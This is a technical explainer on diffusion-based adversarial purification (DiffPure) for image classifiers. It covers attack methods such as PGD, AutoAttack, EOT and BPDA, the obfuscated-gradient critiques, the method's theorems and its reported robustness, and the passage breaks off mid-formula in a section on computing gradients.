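# Diffusion-based adversarial purification: how it works and how well it withstands attack

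## Adversarial examples, purification and diffusion models: the background

Diffusion-based adversarial purification protects an image classifier, a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, against images altered to mislead it. The defence adds random noise to every image, removes the noise with a diffusion model (the type of generative network behind many image generators), and then passes the result to the classifier. The attacker's alteration is small, so the hope is that it will be removed along with the noise. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure. Researchers have disagreed ever since about how much protection it gives, largely because such defences are hard to attack well and weak attacks make a defence look stronger than it is.

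### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual formal version. Let $g$ be a classifier that computes one score $g_k$ per class, and let $x$ be an image that $g$ correctly assigns to class $c$. Then $z$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

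$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad d(x, z) \leq \epsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^n.$$

The last condition ensures that $z$ is a valid image, with $n$ colour values between 0 and 1. Here $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget, and $d$ measures distance.

Most papers limit the attacker's changes to an image using one of two distances. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single colour value. On CIFAR-10, which contains 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255, so the attacker may change each of an image's 3,072 colour values by up to 8 of the 255 steps on the colour scale. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, the limit is usually 4/255. The $\ell_2$ distance is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, and 0.5 is a common limit on CIFAR-10. Changing every colour value by the full 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ distance of about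 1.74, so the two limits allow quite different attacks, and accuracies under one are not comparable with accuracies under the other.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the same kind of definition. In slides for that paper, Athalye and colleagues concede that the definition is incomplete, because any input crafted to fool a network matters, but they add that this broader notion is hard to formalise.

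Results also depend on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the classifier's architecture and weights and all the details of the defence. Athalye and colleagues withhold only the random draws that the defence will make at test time, though the attacker knows their distribution. A black-box attacker cannot see the weights and has to work from the classifier's outputs, for instance by training a substitute network in the hope that inputs that fool it also fool the target. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, test only against white-box attackers, because those are the hardest to defend against. An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it.

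Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after a given attack. True robustness depends on the worst permitted perturbation of each image, which an attack searches for but may not find. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) points out that a suboptimal search therefore gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. If an attack causes errors on 30 of 100 images, the true robust accuracy is at most 70%, and a better attack can only lower that figure. A single working attack is enough to refute a defence, but proving that the defence is robust would require ruling out every attack.

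### How attacks search, and the rival defence

Most white-box attacks follow gradients. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at or near the original image and repeats the update

$$x_{i+1} = \Pi\big(x_i + \alpha_i\, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(f(x_i), y)\big).$$

Here $L$ is a loss that grows as the output of the classifier $f$ moves away from the true label $y$. Its gradient gives the direction in which to change each colour value to raise the loss. The attack takes a small step $\alpha_i$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi$ brings the result back within the perturbation limit if it exceeds it.

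PGD can fail simply because the step size is wrong or because the classifier is so confident that the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero. Croce and Hein show that dividing a network's output scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, can make an ineffective PGD attack effective. To address these failures, they combine four attacks that need no tuning into AutoAttack: two PGD variants that choose their own step sizes and use different losses, one that looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and one that searches at random without gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one of 49 deterministic models from published defences, and the gap exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models.

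Attackers handle randomised defences with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several random runs of the defence. For non-differentiable defences, they use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence forwards but replaces it with a simple function, often the identity, when computing gradients.

The main rival to purification is adversarial training, which builds attacks into the training of the classifier itself. Ordinary training picks weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training makes the average worst-case loss small:

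$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big].$$

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) uses PGD to approximate the inner maximum, then trains the network on the images PGD finds. PGD reduces an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to roughly 0%. When Croce and Hein tested the paper's network, it had 87.14% accuracy on clean images and 44.04% under AutoAttack. The best model in their 2020 comparison, which had extra training data, reached 59.53% under AutoAttack. Training this way takes more computation, lowers accuracy on clean images, and tends to protect better against the type of attack used in training than against other types.

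### Purifiers before diffusion models

Purification cleans the input and leaves the classifier unchanged. The cleaning model is trained on ordinary images, without knowledge of the attack and usually without the classifier, so an operator could in principle place it in front of a system already in use.

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) hypothesised that adversarial examples work because they lie in regions where natural images are improbable and a classifier has learned little. To test this, they trained a PixelCNN, a generative model that assigns a probability to an image by predicting each colour value from the ones before it. It typically gave adversarial images probabilities several orders of magnitude below those of clean ones. Random perturbations also lowered the probability, but without doing comparable damage to the classifier, so low probability alone does not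 explain the classifier's errors. To purify an image, PixelDefend sets each colour value in turn to the most probable value within a small range around the original. On CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues reported that accuracy under the strongest attack they tried rose from 32% to 70%.

Defense-GAN (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) replaces the input image with one made by a generative adversarial network, whose generator $G$ turns a short vector $v$ into an image. For an input $x$, it searches for the $v$ that minimises $\|G(v) - x\|_2^2$, using 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random starts, and classifies $G(v)$ in place of $x$. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a one-step gradient attack cut one classifier's accuracy from 99.7% to 21.7%; with Defense-GAN, its accuracy under attack was 98.8%. Samangouei and colleagues explained this partly by noting that a gradient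 attack would have to carry the gradient back through every step of the search. With 25 steps instead of 200, accuracy under attack was 94.7%. Longer searches also reconstruct the image better, so this comparison does not show whether the extra steps removed more of the perturbation or just made the gradient harder to use.

A third family relies on energy-based models, which assign each image an energy $U(x)$ that is low where images are probable. Langevin sampling cleans an image by repeating

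$$X_{k+1} = X_k - \frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla U(X_k) + \tau Z_k,$$

where the gradient term moves the image towards lower energy and the Gaussian noise $Z_k$ shakes it. Early versions took about ten steps. One of them, JEM, had a reported robust accuracy of 47.6% on CIFAR-10, which Croce and Hein reduced to 9.92%.

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, ran chains of 1,500 steps. They argued that a long enough chain removes the perturbation but stays near images of the same class for long enough that the image can still be classified correctly. Chains of up to 100 steps gave almost no robustness. At 1,500 steps, the defended classifier's accuracy was 84.12% on clean images, 78.91% against an attack on the bare classifier, and 54.90% against BPDA with EOT, an attack that takes account of the purifier. Most of the drop from 78.91% to 54.90% presumably comes from taking the purifier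 into account, since the purifier and the perturbation limit were the same for both attacks.

*Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models* (Yoon, Hwang and Lee, 2021) cut purification from more than a thousand network calls per image to about ten steps, and its method is the direct forerunner of diffusion purification. The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.25 to the possibly attacked image and then repeats $x_t = x_{t-1} + \alpha_{t-1}\, s_\theta(x_{t-1})$, where the network $s_\theta$ has learned which way to move a noisy image to make it cleaner. The noise masks the much smaller perturbation and makes the input resemble the noisy images on which the network trained. Yoon and colleagues added it because the version without noise had proved vulnerable to an attack that estimated gradients through the whole purification. Because the noise makes the result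 random, they averaged the classifier's output over several purifications. They reported 69.71% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

### Obfuscated gradients

Later attacks disproved many of these figures. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference in 2018, all presented as robust to white-box attacks, and found that seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients. Such a defence leaves the classifier vulnerable but denies the attacker a gradient that is useful for finding adversarial examples. The defence may include an operation with no correct gradient, its randomness may make the gradient from a single run misleading, or a long chain of computations may make the gradient vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues' attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially.

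PixelDefend and Defense-GAN were among the seven. PixelDefend's claimed accuracy with an ordinarily trained classifier was 46% at a perturbation limit of 0.031, about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9% by computing gradients with BPDA. Placing PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier did not improve on that classifier's accuracy alone.

Defense-GAN is the more instructive case because the attack exposed a flaw in the idea as well as the implementation. The generator can produce adversarial examples, images $G(v)$ that look like the original digit but that the classifier gets wrong. A perfect projection onto the generator's images would return such an input unchanged, so in principle the defence offers no protection. In practice, the BPDA attack succeeded on only 45% of images, because the search is imperfect and disturbs these inputs. The finding also weakens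 the premise behind PixelDefend, since an image can be plausible under a generative model and still fool a classifier.

Athalye and colleagues listed five symptoms of the problem:

- one-step attacks beat iterative ones;
- black-box attacks beat white-box ones;
- attacks with no perturbation limit fall short of 100% success;
- random search finds adversarial examples where gradients do not;
- a larger budget does not help the attacker.

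Many later researchers treated the absence of these symptoms as proof that a defence did not obfuscate gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the list misses some cases, particularly among defences that inject random noise, and is not a conclusive test. The claims made for adversarial training, by contrast, held up in the 2018 study.

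Four years later, Croce and colleagues repeated the exercise on nine defences that run an iterative procedure at test time, either to clean the input or to adjust the model. All nine were less robust than originally reported. One purifier adjusts the image until the classifier's outputs are consistent across altered copies. Its robust accuracy fell from 51.02% to 3.7% when the attack used gradients from the intermediate images as well as the final one. Four defences made an already robust classifier less robust. The defences required 2 to 518 times as much computation as the plain classifier.

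The strongest attack in Yoon and colleagues' original evaluation of their purifier was BPDA with the identity. Croce and colleagues noticed that no approximation was necessary, since the purifier consists only of differentiable network calls. They took gradients through the whole procedure, averaged them over 200 random runs, and measured a robust accuracy of 33.7% instead of 69.71%. The bare classifier scores 0%, so the purifier had made this attack harder, at 176 times the inference time. BPDA had exposed PixelDefend, but it revealed only about half of this purifier's weakness. The most effective attack differed between defences, and Croce and colleagues concluded that evaluators have to fit the attack to each defence.

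### How diffusion models add and remove noise

A diffusion model learns to undo a gradual corruption of images by Gaussian noise. In the discrete version, the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), the forward process runs over $T$ steps. Step $t$ shrinks the image slightly and adds noise of variance $\beta_t$. The steps combine into one formula, so nobody has to simulate them one at a time:

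$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad \bar\alpha_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t}(1-\beta_s).$$

A common schedule, which Lee and Kim use, has 1,000 steps with $\beta_t$ rising from 0.0001 to 0.02. Less than 1% of the original image's signal strength is left after all 1,000 steps. After 100 steps, about 95% is left and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. Diffusion models usually put colour values on a scale from −1 to 1, where a perturbation of 8/255 becomes about 0.06. The noise after 100 steps is therefore roughly five times as large as the biggest change the attacker is allowed to make.

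The network $\varepsilon_\theta$ receives a noisy image and the step number and learns to predict the noise, by minimising the average of $\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$ over random images, steps and noise draws. A prediction of the noise is also a guess at the clean image, because one can solve the forward formula for it:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

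Many clean images could have led to the same noisy one, and the guess that minimizes expected squared error is their average. At high noise levels that average is blurry, so diffusion models usually denoise in many small steps.

Other papers describe the same network in terms of the score, $\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$, which points in the direction that increases a noisy image's probability fastest. The score is approximately $-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. Tweedie's formula links the two descriptions by giving the average clean image behind a noisy observation $y$ as $y + \sigma^2 \nabla \log p(y)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. New score-based purifiers are still appearing, such as *PurSAMERE* (2026), which is motivated by a weakness of methods that simply climb towards higher probability. These methods can stall where the learned score is zero for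 the wrong reasons, such as an error in the model.

To generate an image, the reverse process starts from pure noise and works back to $t = 0$. A purifier starts partway, from a noised version of its input. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, give a formula for one DDPM step that is equivalent to

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - \beta_t\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\,/\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}} + \sigma_t z.$$

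The numerator removes a little of the predicted noise. The last term then adds a smaller amount of fresh Gaussian noise $z$, so two runs from the same noisy image end in different places. In continuous time, the same procedure is a reverse stochastic differential equation (SDE),

$$dx = \big[f(x,t) - g(t)^2\,\nabla_x \log p_t(x)\big]\,dt + g(t)\,d\bar{w},$$

where time runs backwards, $f$ and $g$ describe the forward corruption, and $d\bar{w}$ supplies the fresh noise.

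A deterministic sampler leaves the fresh noise out. The denoising diffusion implicit model (DDIM) forms the guess $\hat{x}_0$ and moves it back to the next lower noise level with the noise it has just predicted:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

The same formula works for larger steps, so DDIM can denoise an image with far fewer network calls. Its continuous counterpart is an ordinary differential equation (ODE), which drops the noise term from the SDE and halves the score term. If the score is exact, both equations produce the same distribution of images at every noise level, although individual paths differ. A purifier with a deterministic sampler is still random, because it adds noise to the input before denoising. DDPM and the SDE also add random noise at every denoising step.

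This construction unintentionally reintroduces two of the three causes of obfuscated gradients, because its output is random and its computation is very deep. DiffPure calls its network hundreds of times per image, and each call passes through tens of layers. In total, Kang and colleagues count thousands of layers between the attacker's pixels and the classifier's output.

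## How DiffPure cleans an image, and the robustness it reported

DiffPure combines an existing diffusion model with an existing ordinary classifier and trains neither further. For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues took the diffusion model from *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020). For ImageNet, they used a public model trained on 256×256 photographs without class labels. The main setting to choose is the diffusion time $t^*$, which ranges from 0 (no noise) to 1 (almost pure noise).

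### The algorithm

The purifier treats every input $x_a$ the same way, attacked or not. It starts by adding all the noise at once:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad \alpha(t) = e^{-\int_0^t \beta(s)\,ds}.$$

This is the continuous-time version of the DDPM noising formula. The function $\beta(t)$ sets how fast noise enters and rises linearly with $t$.

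Next, the purifier solves the reverse SDE from $t^*$ back to 0. The equation has no closed-form solution, so the program approximates it in small steps of length $h = 0.001$:

$$x(t-h) = x(t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\big[x(t) + 2\,s_\theta(x(t),t)\big]h + \sqrt{\beta(t)\,h}\;z.$$

Inside the bracket, the $x(t)$ term reverses the shrinking that came with the noise, and $s_\theta$ is the learned score. As in the DDPM step, $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise. Each step calls the network once, so $t^* = 0.1$ takes 100 calls and $t^* = 0.15$ takes 150. When Nie and colleagues made the steps ten times smaller, robust accuracy barely changed.

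Finally, the classifier labels the purified image once, whereas Yoon and colleagues had averaged the classifier's output over several purifications. The same photograph can therefore get different labels on different runs.

### Two theorems and a trade-off

Nie and colleagues support the method with two theorems. One concerns the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which is zero only when they are identical. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of clean images after noising to time $t$, and $q_t$ the distribution of attacked images after the same noising. Then

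$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t} D_{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t) = -\frac{1}{2}\,g(t)^2 \int p_t(x)\,\big\|\nabla \log p_t(x) - \nabla \log q_t(x)\big\|^2\,dx \;\leq\; 0,$$

where $g(t)^2 = \beta(t)$. The divergence keeps falling until the two distributions coincide. With enough noise, then, attacked images as a group look statistically like clean ones, and a reverse process that turns noised clean images back into clean images should do much the same for the attacked group.

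The other theorem limits how far the purified image $\hat{x}(0)$ can end up from the clean image $x$. It assumes that the length of the score never exceeds $\frac{1}{2}C_s$. If $\delta$ is the attacker's perturbation, then with probability at least $1-\eta$

$$\|\hat{x}(0) - x\| \;\leq\; \|\delta\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)}-1}\;C_\eta + \gamma(t^*)\,C_s, \qquad \gamma(t^*) = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_0^{t^*}\beta(s)\,ds.$$

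The constant $C_\eta = \sqrt{2d + 4\sqrt{d\log(1/\eta)} + 4\log(1/\eta)}$ depends on the number of colour values $d$ and the accepted failure probability $\eta$. Both terms after $\|\delta\|$ grow with $t^*$.

The theorem on convergence of the distributions favours a large $t^*$, but the distance bound favours a small one. Nie and colleagues infer that the best value lies in between, large enough to remove the small, local changes an attacker makes and small enough to keep the overall structure that identifies the object. They expect it to be fairly low because adversarial perturbations are small.

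### Why neither theorem guarantees the correct label

The convergence theorem is about whole populations of images. *LoRID* (2024) makes this explicit in proving a version for the discrete DDPM process. Its proof splits the divergence at one step into the divergence at the next step plus a nonnegative remainder. The proof doesn't require the second population to be adversarial, so the result also applies to photographs of cats and photographs of dogs, which become harder to tell apart as noise increases.

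Even a divergence of zero would not guarantee that purified points get the correct label. For example, if data is spread evenly around a circle, with one class on the left half and another on the right, an attacker can rotate every point by a few degrees without changing the overall distribution. Some points near the border will then have crossed it, and a purifier that returns plausible points won't necessarily move them back, because they are already plausible.

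Noise can cause the same error without an attacker. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, illustrate this with data in two clusters, centred at 1 and −1. After noising, a point from the cluster at 1 can follow a reverse path to the cluster at −1 and end up as a typical data point of the wrong class. *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) describes a related problem for purifiers that push images towards higher probability. If the most probable region lies around the boundary between two classes, these purifiers move nearby images towards that boundary and can change their labels.

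The distance bound applies to individual images, but it is too loose to guarantee a correct label. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *ADBM* that it always exceeds $\|\delta\|$, the size of the perturbation. The attacked image is exactly that far from the clean one and is misclassified, so a purified image could satisfy the bound and still be misclassified. Minimizing the bound alone would mean setting $t^* = 0$, which would skip purification entirely.

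The proof shows where the looseness comes from. It separates the reverse SDE into a linear part and the part that contains the score. For the linear part alone, the end point is

$$x'(0) = x + \delta + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)}-1}\;(\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2),$$

with $\varepsilon_1$ the noise added at the start and $\varepsilon_2$ the noise added on the way back. The perturbation $\delta$ survives at full strength, because the reverse process scales it up again by exactly the factor by which noising had shrunk it. Any removal has to come from the score network, and the proof treats the network's contribution only as a possible source of further error. The theorem gives no credit for the denoising on which the defence relies. Whether purified images really end up closer to the clean ones is therefore a question for measurement.

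### How much of the perturbation the noise hides

Nie and colleagues do not print the values of $\beta$, but the appendix of *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* does: $\beta$ rises from 0.1 to 20. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) restates these settings and adds that colour values run from −1 to 1. At $t^* = 0.1$, the value used for the $\ell_\infty$ attack on CIFAR-10,

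$$\int_0^{0.1}\beta(s)\,ds = 0.1 \times 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 19.9 \times 0.1^2 = 0.1095, \qquad \alpha = e^{-0.1095} \approx 0.896.$$

This is the same amount of noise as after 100 DDPM steps, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.104} \approx 0.32$. A perturbation of 8/255, which is 0.063 when pixels are scaled to [-1, 1], shrinks to 0.059 along with the image. The noise's standard deviation is more than five times that, so nobody could tell from a single colour value whether the attacker had altered it.

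A classifier, however, combines all 3,072 values. The attacker chose the changes to work together, while the noise is independent in each value and largely averages out. If every value changes by the full 8/255, the perturbation has a length of $0.059 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 3.3$ after shrinking. The noise still has a standard deviation of 0.32 along the direction of the perturbation, so the attack shifts the noised image by about ten standard deviations.

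That shift is so large that someone who knew both the clean image and the perturbation would misidentify which version lay under the noise only about once in six million tries. The KL divergence is also large. For two Gaussians with the same variance in every direction, *CLIPure* (2025) gives it as the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance. Here it is about 52, where zero would mean the two were indistinguishable.

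This does not contradict the convergence theorem. The figure of 52 is for one noised image and its attacked copy, whereas the theorem is about the populations of clean and attacked images. The divergence between the populations cannot exceed the average over such pairs. It may be much smaller, because the attacked copy of one photograph can resemble a different clean photograph. Li and colleagues doubt that even the populations come close enough at the noise levels DiffPure uses.

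The calculation rules out the simple explanation that purification works because the noise drowns out the attack. The perturbation is still there after noising, and the network has to remove it as something natural images do not contain. A perturbation may well survive if it resembles what the network has learned as a real feature of another class. The calculation does not show that purification fails, however, because the purifier is given neither the clean image nor the perturbation.

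More noise would hide the attack better, but it would also hide more of the image. Reducing the shift to one standard deviation would take a $t^*$ of about 0.5, which leaves the image at only 28% of its strength, under noise with a standard deviation of 0.96. The distance bound is also too loose to help at these settings. Even at $t^* = 0.1$ and with 95% confidence, its middle term is about 27.5, while the largest allowed perturbation is roughly 3.5 before shrinking. *DiffSmooth* (2023) proves a bound with half the constant by applying the reverse process directly to its input, without first adding noise, but half of 27.5 is still about four times the perturbation.

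### How the tests worked

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure mainly with AutoAttack, a set of attacks that researchers use to compare adversarially trained classifiers. They ran two versions. The standard version contains all four attacks and suits deterministic defences. The version for random defences contains two PGD variants and averages each gradient over 20 runs of the purifier (EOT). According to the notes to their released code, the reported robust accuracy is the lower of the two results. An image therefore still counts as correct if only the less successful version made the classifier mislabel it.

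The number 20 came from a check of how many runs the attack needed. Robust accuracy stopped falling at five runs under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, while an attack that bends the image needed 20. The number of runs made no visible difference under the $\ell_2$ attack.

White-box attacks need gradients through all the reverse steps, and storing every intermediate result takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recomputes the path by solving a second SDE and keeps memory use constant. They described the resulting gradients as full, but later work found them too inaccurate for a strong attack.

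The attacks take so much computation that the tests were also limited to 512 randomly chosen images, the same ones throughout. Most of the competing classifiers scored about the same on this subset as on the full test set. But ten of eleven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks did better on the subset under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, by up to three percentage points, so these images may be slightly easy. The published error bars reflect variation between runs with different random seeds but not the choice of images, which adds an uncertainty of about two points to an accuracy near 70%.

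### Results under AutoAttack

The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, that Nie and colleagues reported. The last column gives the accuracy of the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture that used no extra training data.

| Dataset and limit | Classifier | $t^*$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best adversarially trained rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 0.1 | 89.02 | 70.64 | 65.24 |
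| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 0.1 | 90.07 | 71.29 | 66.60 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | WideResNet-28-10 | 0.075 | 91.03 | 78.58 | 78.32 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 0.075 | 92.68 | 80.60 | 80.86 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 0.15 | 67.79 | 40.93 | 37.89 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | WideResNet-50-2 | 0.15 | 71.16 | 44.39 | 39.25 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | DeiT-S | 0.15 | 73.63 | 43.18 | 35.50 |

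On CIFAR-10, DiffPure leads adversarial training by about five points under the $\ell_\infty$ limit. Under the $\ell_2$ limit the two are level, and a larger network trained with extra data is slightly ahead at 81.44%. Placing DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier raised robust accuracy further.

DiffPure's lead on ImageNet is largest for DeiT-S, a vision transformer. Training recipes designed for convolutional networks do not carry over directly to transformers, whereas a purifier works with either. However, the competing method's 35.50% was taken from its own paper, not measured on the same 512 images. For ResNet-50, the three-point margin is not much larger than the error bar of 1.96.

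These comparisons also depend on AutoAttack being about equally strong against both kinds of defence. The attack uses exact gradients for the adversarially trained networks, which are deterministic, but only approximate gradients for DiffPure, which is random. If the attack is weaker against DiffPure, that could make DiffPure look more robust than it is.

### Unseen attacks and other purifiers

DiffPure's clearest advantage over adversarially trained networks was on attacks they had not been trained against. Nie and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, $t^* = 0.125$ and three attacks: $\ell_\infty$ at 8/255, $\ell_2$ at 1, and StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their colours. DiffPure's robust accuracies were 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0%, respectively. A network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks had 49.0%, 19.2% and 4.8%. One trained against StAdv had 53.9%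 on that attack and almost zero on the other two.

DiffPure beat the best of the earlier defences designed for unseen attacks by 30 percentage points under $\ell_\infty$, 36 under $\ell_2$ and 5.4 under StAdv. The purifier never trains on any attack, so it cannot overfit to a particular type, and this part of the argument does not depend on the exact percentages. The percentages were measured using the same kind of gradients as the AutoAttack results.

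Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with older purifiers using BPDA with EOT, because many of those purifiers could not supply full gradients. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 81.40%, against 70.01% for Yoon and colleagues' purifier and 54.90% for Hill and colleagues'. The same version of DiffPure had 70.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, so the BPDA result overstated its robustness by at least 10.76 points.

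DiffPure was also tested on photographs of faces from the CelebA-HQ dataset, with a larger perturbation limit of 16/255 and classifiers that detect a single attribute. For eyeglasses, its robust accuracy was 90.63%, compared with 75.00% for the best purifier built on another type of generative model. For smiling, which is harder to recognise, DiffPure had 59.12% and the best such purifier had 40.40%. These results used $t^* = 0.5$, a noise level that removes most of an image's detail. Clean accuracy was still 93.77% for eyeglasses but was down to 87.62% for smiling. The amount of noise a purifier can add without losing too much accuracy evidently depends on how fine a distinction the classifier has to make.

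Attacks that did not use DiffPure's gradients did much less damage. Adversarial images made against the bare CIFAR-10 classifier reduced its accuracy to 0%, but the defended classifier still got 89.58% of them right. Under Square Attack, the random-search part of AutoAttack, the defended classifier's accuracy was 85.42%. Nie and colleagues took this as evidence that DiffPure does not hide its gradients. The result rules out one of the warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues, which is that black-box attacks beat white-box ones. But it shows only that attacks worked better with the available gradients than without any, and random search works poorly against a defence whose outputs vary from run to run.

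Nie and colleagues also attacked the purifier alone, trying to make its output as different as possible from its input. This was less effective than using the same PGD variant on the purifier and classifier together to push the image towards a wrong class. Accuracy was 85.04% under the purifier-only attack and 75.91% under the joint attack.

### Choosing the noise level and the sampler

Nie and colleagues varied $t^*$ on CIFAR-10 to find the best value. As $t^*$ grew, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose and then fell under all three attacks, as the trade-off predicts. In the text, they give the best values as 0.075 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.1 for $\ell_2$, but their main results use 0.1 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.075 for $\ell_2$. The text is probably wrong, since they go on to say that the $\ell_2$ attack perturbs images least and so needs the least noise. The worked example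 also supports the lower value for $\ell_2$, because at $t^* = 0.075$ an $\ell_2$ perturbation of 0.5 shifts the noised image by only about four standard deviations.

The best value of $t^*$ may also depend on the attack used to measure robustness. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with exact gradients and a five-step deterministic sampler. Between $t^* = 0.1$ and $t^* = 0.15$, clean accuracy fell from 92.38% to 87.89%, while robust accuracy rose from 42.16% to 49.02% and was still rising at the last value they tried. Their sampler also differed from the one in the original experiment, so the two curves are not directly comparable, but an operator who tunes $t^*$ against a weak attack could easily choose too little noise.

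Drawing $t^*$ at random for each image made no clear difference to robust accuracy, which averaged 72.14% with values between 0.085 and 0.115 and 69.21% with values between 0.075 and 0.125. Both are close to the 70.64% for a fixed $t^*$, given error bars of 1.45 and 2.74 points.

The choice of sampler mattered far more. Nie and colleagues kept the diffusion model and $t^*$ the same but replaced the reverse SDE with the corresponding ODE, which adds no fresh noise while denoising. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 89.02% to 90.79%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. A form of Langevin sampling, which uses only the score for clean images and skips the initial noising, reached 38.54% robust accuracy.

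Nie and colleagues suggested that the ODE is more vulnerable because its paths are deterministic, and that Langevin sampling suffers because the score for clean images is unreliable on perturbed ones. Another possible explanation for the ODE's lower robustness is that the SDE was only harder to attack, since fresh noise at each of 100 steps makes the attacker's gradients less reliable. Results from Li and colleagues favour this explanation. With exact gradients and 100 reverse steps, robust accuracy was 45.83% for a random sampler and 41.21% for a deterministic one. The gap had shrunk from 31 points to less than five, almost entirely because the random sampler did worse.

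### Cost and admitted limits

Nie and colleagues name two main limitations. One is speed, since purification time grows in proportion to $t^*$. On a V100 graphics processor, classifying a CIFAR-10 image took 0.055 seconds without DiffPure and 10.56 seconds with it at $t^* = 0.1$, about 190 times as long. An ImageNet image at $t^* = 0.15$ took 17.14 seconds instead of 0.062. Nie and colleagues concluded that the method was unsuitable for real-time use and expected faster samplers to help. Newer hardware reduces the delay but doesn't eliminate it. Nguyen and colleagues measured 4.13 seconds per ImageNet image on an H100, with 100 reverse steps.

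The other limitation is that diffusion models are sensitive to an image's colours, and Nie and colleagues state that DiffPure cannot defend against corruptions that change them.

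## Computing gradients through many denoising steps

To attack DiffPure with PGD, an attacker needs to know how each colour value of the input affects the classifier's loss after purification. Software normally computes this by backpropagation, which records every layer's intermediate results during the forward pass, then uses them to work out the gradient layer by layer from the loss back to the input. Each reverse step runs a network with tens of layers, so the record grows in proportion to the number of steps. Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 steps for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet into a graphics processor with 40 GB of memory, but DiffPure takes 100 steps on CIFAR-10 and 150 on ImageNet.

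Attackers have used four methods to get around this limit. BPDA leaves the purifier out of the gradient, the adjoint method solves an equation for the gradient, a surrogate process replaces the purifier with a shorter one, and checkpointing recomputes the intermediate results one segment at a time. Measured robustness depends heavily on which method is used. When Lee and Kim switched from BPDA to a surrogate process, DiffPure's measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.45% to 46.84%.

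All four methods start from the same formula. Let $P$ be the purifier with its random draws held fixed, $f$ the classifier and $y$ the true label. By the chain rule,

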